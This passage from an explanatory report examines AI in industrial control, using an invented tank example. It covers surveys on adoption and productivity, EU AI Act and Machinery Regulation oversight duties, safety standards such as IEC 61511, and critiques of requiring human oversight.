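The Census Bureau also asked firms that use AI how AI had affected their employees' tasks. Nationally, 10.1 per cent had used it to replace an employee's task, 16.1 per cent had used it to replace existing software or equipment, and 51.5 per cent chose "none of the above", according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

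*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* says in its abstract that 66 per cent of users rely on AI solely to augment tasks. This must be a share of a smaller group than all firms with AI, because more than half of those firms chose "none of the above". That group is at most the 48.5 per cent that chose something else, so no more than about 32 per cent of firms with AI, or 6 per cent of all firms, used it only to augment tasks. Augmentation is still much more common than replacement, but most firms with AI reported neither.

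These answers also don't correspond to whether a system advises or acts. The table shows how a manager might answer for four systems on the tank.

| AI on the tank | Likely survey answer | Role in the process |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts the level, which an operator used to work out | Replaced a task | Augmentation |
| Recommends 75 and waits | Supported a task | Augmentation |
| Writes 75 while an operator watches | Replaced or supported a task | Automation |
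| Takes over from an older predictive controller | Replaced software or equipment | Automation |

The *Proposed Supplement Questions*, drafted for an earlier round of the survey, made a finer distinction by letting firms say whether AI replaced or supported work, separately for labour and for existing equipment. But a manager whose AI recommends set points and one whose AI changes them directly could both have ticked "support". A plainer question for a plant would be what happens to the equipment if nobody responds to the AI.

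AI companies use "automation" and "augmentation" in yet another way. Anthropic, for example, has sorted conversations with its Claude models into automation, where a person hands over a whole task, and augmentation, where the person and Claude work through it together. An engineer who has Claude write a complete maintenance report would count under automation, although no equipment moves. An operator who discusses the batch with Claude and then types in 75 would count under augmentation. In the plant, both would be augmentation because a person still decides what to do. Such data also leave out the controller at ENEOS, because it runs the valves without a conversation.

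### Productivity after adoption

McElheran and colleagues found that AI use in factories was initially associated with lower productivity. Among otherwise similar plants in 2021, one standard deviation more AI use went with 1.33 per cent lower productivity, measured as output for a given amount of labour, capital and other inputs.

A second method gave an estimated productivity loss of about 44 per cent. It compares plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants whose managers did not, and assumes that this difference affects productivity only through AI use. The estimate applies to the roughly 3 per cent of plants whose adoption depended on such expertise, and the researchers don't present it as typical or definitive. A manager who has never considered AI may also not name expertise as an obstacle, so the two groups could differ in other ways.

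The losses were concentrated in plants more than 25 years old. In those plants, AI use was associated with weaker use of management routines such as setting production targets and regularly reviewing performance figures, which the researchers estimate explains about half of the loss. These routines are one way that workers' knowledge of a plant reaches its managers, so a plant that drops them when it installs AI may lose information that its sensors never recorded.

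Later results were better. Among about 55,000 manufacturing firms, those that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. Firms with AI use one standard deviation higher had 0.8 per cent more growth in employment, while employment in the whole sector fell by 1.5 per cent. This comparison includes only firms that survived, so it may overstate AI's benefits. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) reports a newer survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. In that survey, 69 per cent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

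### What workers report

The OECD ran the largest of these surveys that included factory workers' views on working with AI. It covered 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries, including Germany, Britain and the United States, according to Lane's Korean-language summary, *AI 관련 사용자 및 노동자 대상 OECD 조사의 주요 결과*. The survey took place in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT, so its results reflect how people felt about an earlier generation of AI.

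Four in five workers who used AI said it had improved their performance, according to the OECD's *AI and work*. But people can misjudge their own performance, as Endsley found with situation awareness. Three in five also feared that AI would replace them within ten years, and two in five worried that it would lower wages, according to The Next Web's *OECD* (2023).

Green, writing for the OECD, notes that the survey reached only people still employed after their company adopted AI. If 10 of every 100 workers lost their jobs and 72 of the remaining 90 were satisfied with the AI, the survey would show 80 per cent satisfaction, although only 72 per cent of the original workers were satisfied.

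The OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* found that many workers trusted their employer to introduce AI well, and that workers fared better where companies trained and consulted them. Companies that do both may also treat workers well in other ways, so the training itself may explain only part of the difference. Trusting an employer is also different from trusting a recommendation. An operator may believe that the company means well and still reject a recommendation because the valve is sticking.

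Green also warns that poorly introduced AI can make work more intense and leave people less freedom in how they do it. This can happen even when AI only advises, for example when operators must explain every recommended set point they reject.

Software that instructs, monitors or evaluates staff, known as "algorithmic management", is already common. Alibaba's packing instructions are one example. In a separate OECD survey of managers, 90 per cent in the United States said their firm provided at least one such tool, compared with between 76 and 81 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

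None of these surveys separates control-room operators from other workers. The evidence on operators comes from much smaller groups, such as TenneT's eight GridOptions users and the mines' truck controllers. A better survey would question operators before their plant adopts AI and again two years later, including those who have since left. It would ask how often they rejected the AI's advice, whether they could stop the AI without asking anyone, and when they last ran the process by hand.

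## What laws and standards require of the human role

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, and whether an operator can stop an AI without asking anyone is becoming a legal question in the EU. Engineers who design protection for chemical plants, however, assume that people often fail to respond in time, and their standards limit how much a plant may rely on human response.

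### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The current text of the Act's *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice faults, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article treats as a particular concern with AI that only advises.

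Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, a human on the loop is enough in principle, so a learned controller could write the tank's set point by itself as long as an operator could watch it, overrule it and switch it off. But oversight must also suit the system's risks and autonomy, so a regulator could argue that some actions need approval.

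The supplier must build the system to allow this kind of oversight. *Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires the company using the system to assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The table gives the current dates, from the legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the original dates, from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

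| High-risk AI | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including safety components in electricity, gas, heating and water supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before these dates are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A power company that installs a learned controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14. The amended law does not define a significant change, so it is unclear whether retraining the model would count.

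### Which plant systems count as high-risk

The invented tank stands on a chemical site, and chemical production is not on the Act's list of critical infrastructure. The tank's AI would therefore probably fall outside Article 14 unless it were a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) excludes oil refining, as well as safety components in nuclear energy production, which separate nuclear law covers.

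Suppose instead that the tank holds drinking water and that the government has designated the water company a critical entity, which the draft also requires. The AI is then high-risk only if it is a safety component, which under the amended law means that its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or that its failure would endanger them. An AI used solely to optimise performance does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

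An AI that closes the shutoff valve to prevent an overflow would clearly qualify as high-risk. One that picks set points to save pumping costs probably would not, especially since under the draft, companies should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The tank's separate interlock is such a backup, so it could take the AI out of the high-risk category and remove the legal duty to oversee it. That is reasonable if the interlock works, but at Buncefield the backup switch had been left inoperable.

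The Commission's examples show how hard the line is to draw for AI that advises.

| AI system in the Commission's draft | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes |
| Measures pressure in a drinking-water network | Yes |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Warns a grid control centre of a coming outage, as one of several safeguards | No |
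| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline that has independent safety systems | No |

The third and fifth systems are very similar, but the draft excludes the fifth because it only enriches a human decision. It is hard to see why a human check would make this system low-risk when an earlier paragraph states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification".

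The reason for excluding the outage warning is also weak. The Commission points out that a false warning does not cause an outage, but a warning system can also fail to warn, as FirstEnergy's alarms did before the 2003 blackout.

These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission has said it will adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

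### Machines that move by themselves

The Digital Omnibus also moved machinery from the AI Act's main high-risk rules to the EU's Machinery Regulation, which will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), two European trade union officials, object to this change. They describe a forklift whose AI is meant to brake before a collision. It fails to recognise a person, the brake never engages, and no record shows the driver why. They fear that workers will be blamed for such failures, and argue that responsibility belongs with those who design, make and deploy the machine. In the meantime, manufacturers can follow standards written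 for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani reply that standards cannot create protections missing from the law.

*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated, not dropped. That is fair on timing, since protection for safety components of other products is also delayed until August 2028. The Machinery Regulation will also have some AI rules of its own from January. It requires stricter assessment of safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour (Baker McKenzie, 2025). Such machines must also record data on their safety decisions for a year, but manufacturers keep those records to prove compliance to the authorities, so the forklift driver might never see them.

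The regulation's most specific rule about people covers self-driving mobile machines. The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and alerts when a dangerous situation calls for intervention. The supervisor must also be able to see the working area, directly or on a screen, before stopping, restarting or moving the machine remotely. The machine must not run unless this supervision is active. At Wilpinjong, the trainee had only a small side view of the bulldozer that hit an excavator. With a rule like this, investigators could have checked that view against a definite requirement.

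### Guidance from nine security agencies

The most detailed government advice outside the EU is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from nine security agencies in seven countries, led by the US agency CISA and its Australian counterpart. The advice is voluntary and covers AI in systems that control physical equipment, such as power grids and water treatment works.

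The guidance comes closer than the AI Act to calling for a human in the loop. It advises operators of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices, but it does not ban direct control. Where AI changes how equipment runs, the agencies recommend requiring a person to step in under certain conditions, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

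Much of the advice would help with problems on the tank. Staff should learn to check the AI against other evidence, including their own senses, which would mean walking out to read the gauge when they doubt the level sensor. The company should set limits at which control returns to a system without AI, such as the PID loop. Logs should identify the AI separately from human users, so that a set point the AI wrote does not appear under the operator's name. The company should also compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

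The agencies list keeping people trained for emergencies as one benefit of having them in the loop, but this claim needs more support. By Bainbridge's argument, an operator who only presses "accept" gets very little practice. The agencies also warn in the guidance that relying on AI can erode manual skills, so operators at a plant that follows it would still need to practice by hand.

### How much credit an operator gets

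The process industries have a much older way of deciding how far to trust people. IEC 61511, the international standard for their safety systems, requires the protective functions that act when ordinary control fails to be separate enough from it that the failure cannot disable them. On the tank, the PID loop is part of ordinary control and the interlock is a protective function.

A learned controller that chooses set points counts as ordinary control, as a PID loop does. The plant may not assume that ordinary control fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, which is also the limit that HSE applies. Even if the supplier has data suggesting that its AI would lose control of the level only once a century, the safety calculation must still use 11 years, unless the plant develops and tests the controller as a safety system.

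An operator's response to an alarm can count as a layer of protection only if the alarm does not depend on the equipment that has failed, and the operator has a clear action to take and enough time to take it. If the alarm runs on the ordinary control system, the plant may assume at most a tenfold reduction in the frequency of accidents from the response.

The table shows how reliable the interlock has to be if the company will accept one overflow in 10,000 years. The standard groups protective functions into safety integrity levels (SIL). A SIL 1 function fails between once in 10 and once in 100 times it is needed, and a SIL 2 function between once in 100 and once in 1,000.

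| Operator's response to the alarm | Level reaches the interlock | Interlock may fail at most | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as a factor of ten | Every 110 years | 1 time in 91 | SIL 1 |
| Does not count, because the alarm shares the controller's sensor | Every 11 years | 1 time in 909 | SIL 2 |

The tank's interlock fails one time in 100, which is good enough for the first case but about nine times too often for the second. A careful engineer would use the second case because the tank's alarm and controller share a sensor. A separate alarm sensor would justify using the first, and might well cost less than a better interlock.

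Adding an AI adviser would not justify crediting the operator with a second tenfold reduction in risk. A high-level alarm and a message that the valve has jammed may come from different equipment, but both need the same person to act. If that person is on the phone, both fail. Better advice may still help by leaving more time to respond, but the plant should not multiply the two risk reductions as if they were independent.

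A learned controller could also make the existing protection inadequate. If it runs the tank closer to its limits and the level reaches the interlock's limit twice as often, overflows become twice as frequent with the same interlock. The engineers should therefore recalculate the risk before giving the AI control of the set point. They should also make sure the AI cannot change the interlock's limit or hold its valve open. The AI can safely read the interlock's sensor through a one-way connection.

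IEC 61511 lets a simple device act without anyone's approval and credits the person watching with little risk reduction. The AI Act makes a person's ability to intervene one of its main safeguards but does not require an estimate of how often that person would succeed.

### AI inside a safety function

Putting a learned model inside the interlock itself would be much harder to justify. IEC 61508, the parent standard for electronic safety systems, recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. That advice dates from 2010, before today's models, and does little to help engineers decide what evidence would make a newer system acceptable.

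ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, sorts AI by how it affects a safety function. The table applies these categories to the tank.

| Category | Role of the AI | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety function | Decides when to close the shutoff valve |
| A2 | Supports the safety function without making its decisions | Checks the interlock for signs of wear |
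| B | Helps engineers develop the safety function | Helps write the interlock's program |
| C | Affects the safety function indirectly | Picks set points, which changes how often the interlock acts |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function | Summarises old records on an isolated computer |

Both an adviser and a direct controller could fall into category C, because an operator who follows bad advice can also cause the level to reach the interlock. The report also distinguishes AI that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, AI that needs extra methods, and AI for which no adequate method exists yet. A small model with a few fixed rules might belong in the first group, while a large network that nobody can fully inspect would belong in one of the other two.

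A technical report offers guidance, not requirements. ISO and IEC have since worked on a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would set requirements. In December 2025, CISA and its partners still described international AI standards as mostly suited to ordinary computer systems, and warned that AI might not meet the safety standards required for critical infrastructure.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, sets out a simpler scale in its 2023 strategic plan for AI, with four levels of autonomy above a level zero with no AI. At level 1, a machine assists human decisions, and at level 2 it makes recommendations that people check and carry out. At level 3, the machine decides and acts under human supervision, and at level 4 it needs no human involvement. The step from advising to acting comes between levels 2 and 3. The NRC expects higher levels to need closer scrutiny, but the scale is a planning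 tool and does not authorise plants to use AI at any level.

The binding rules for existing US power reactors are stricter about the human role. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and only licensed operators and supervised trainees may work them. Operators must pass an operating test every year to keep their licence. None of these rules mentions AI, but they address more directly than most AI policies the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

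### Responsibility without control

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks that many oversight rules make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect of them. Green also argued that requiring the check anyway makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets those who chose it shift responsibility to the person doing the checking.

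The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the system's reputation, despite having had little control over the system.

This could happen at the tank without anyone intending it. If an operator with five seconds for each recommendation approves one that causes an overflow, a manager can truthfully say that a trained person was in charge, that the person could have rejected the advice, and that the screen warned about automation bias. Wilson and colleagues' complaint about "humanwashing" concerns the same gap between having a person present and having one who can make a difference.

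Green's conclusion about people's ability to oversee AI is too broad for industry. The policies in the study concern government decisions about people, where an official may never learn whether a decision was right, while plant operators often see the result within minutes. The Siemens inspectors who had heatmaps caught nearly all of their AI's mistakes, but many students in the life-support simulator followed a wrong diagnosis. Whether people can oversee an AI depends on the task and the conditions, so it is unsafe to base a rule on the assumption that they can.

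Green's remedy would suit industrial plants well. Before putting an algorithm into service, an organisation would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. If the tank's operators caught only three in ten wrong recommendations in a simulator, the company could not present their approval as a strong safeguard.

### Time, information, training and authority

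Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the failures Green describes come from poor working conditions, and that the law can require better ones. An overseer needs enough time to check the AI, some information from other sources, training that covers the AI's failures, and authority to stop it without fear of punishment. The table shows how far the main rules provide for these conditions.

| Rule | Time | Information | Training | Authority |
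|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not mentioned, though "support" could include it | The system's abilities, limits and output | Required | To reject its output and stop it |
| EU Machinery Regulation, self-driving machines | No minimum | A full view of the machine, plus alerts | Mainly through the maker's instructions | To stop the machine or move it to safety |
| Joint agency guidance (voluntary) | Warns of fast problems but sets no minimum | Explanations and other sensors | Recommended, including manual skills | Operators' organisations should control AI features |
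| IEC 61511 and usual practice | Needed before an operator's response counts | An alarm independent of the failure | Required for safety systems | Usually includes a manual shutdown |
| US reactor licensing | Not set for AI | Not set for AI | Required, with yearly operating tests | Licensed operators may shut down the reactor |

The reply is partly right, because several of these rules contain real duties, and the AI Act's are more specific than simply requiring a human in the loop. The rules cover training best, although the Digital Omnibus weakened one general duty. Companies using any kind of AI once had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they must support that understanding without having to guarantee any particular level.

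Telling operators about automation bias also doesn't ensure that they can resist it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) points out that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between suppliers and the companies using AI. A supplier can add a warning and a button that opens the valve's trend, but only the plant can decide whether the operator has time to look at it.

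Authority is difficult to judge from documents. Article 14 would give the tank's operator a stop button, but an operator who expects a reprimand for lost production may not press it. At ENEOS, operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI. An inspector would learn more by asking the night shift when someone last pressed the button and what happened next than by reading the job description. Yet companies often offer an organisational chart as evidence of oversight, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

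The largest gap in these rules concerns the time people need to check the AI. The AI Act lets companies organise their own staff and resources for oversight, so it sets no limit on how many recommendations one operator must review or how many trucks one controller may supervise. A regulator could close much of this gap without setting a single limit for every plant. It could require each company to measure how long a proper check takes, multiply that by the number of recommendations, and show that the shift has enough people. The tank's 288 daily recommendations would take 9.6 hours to check, and an inspector could see before any accident whether the staffing plan allows for those hours.
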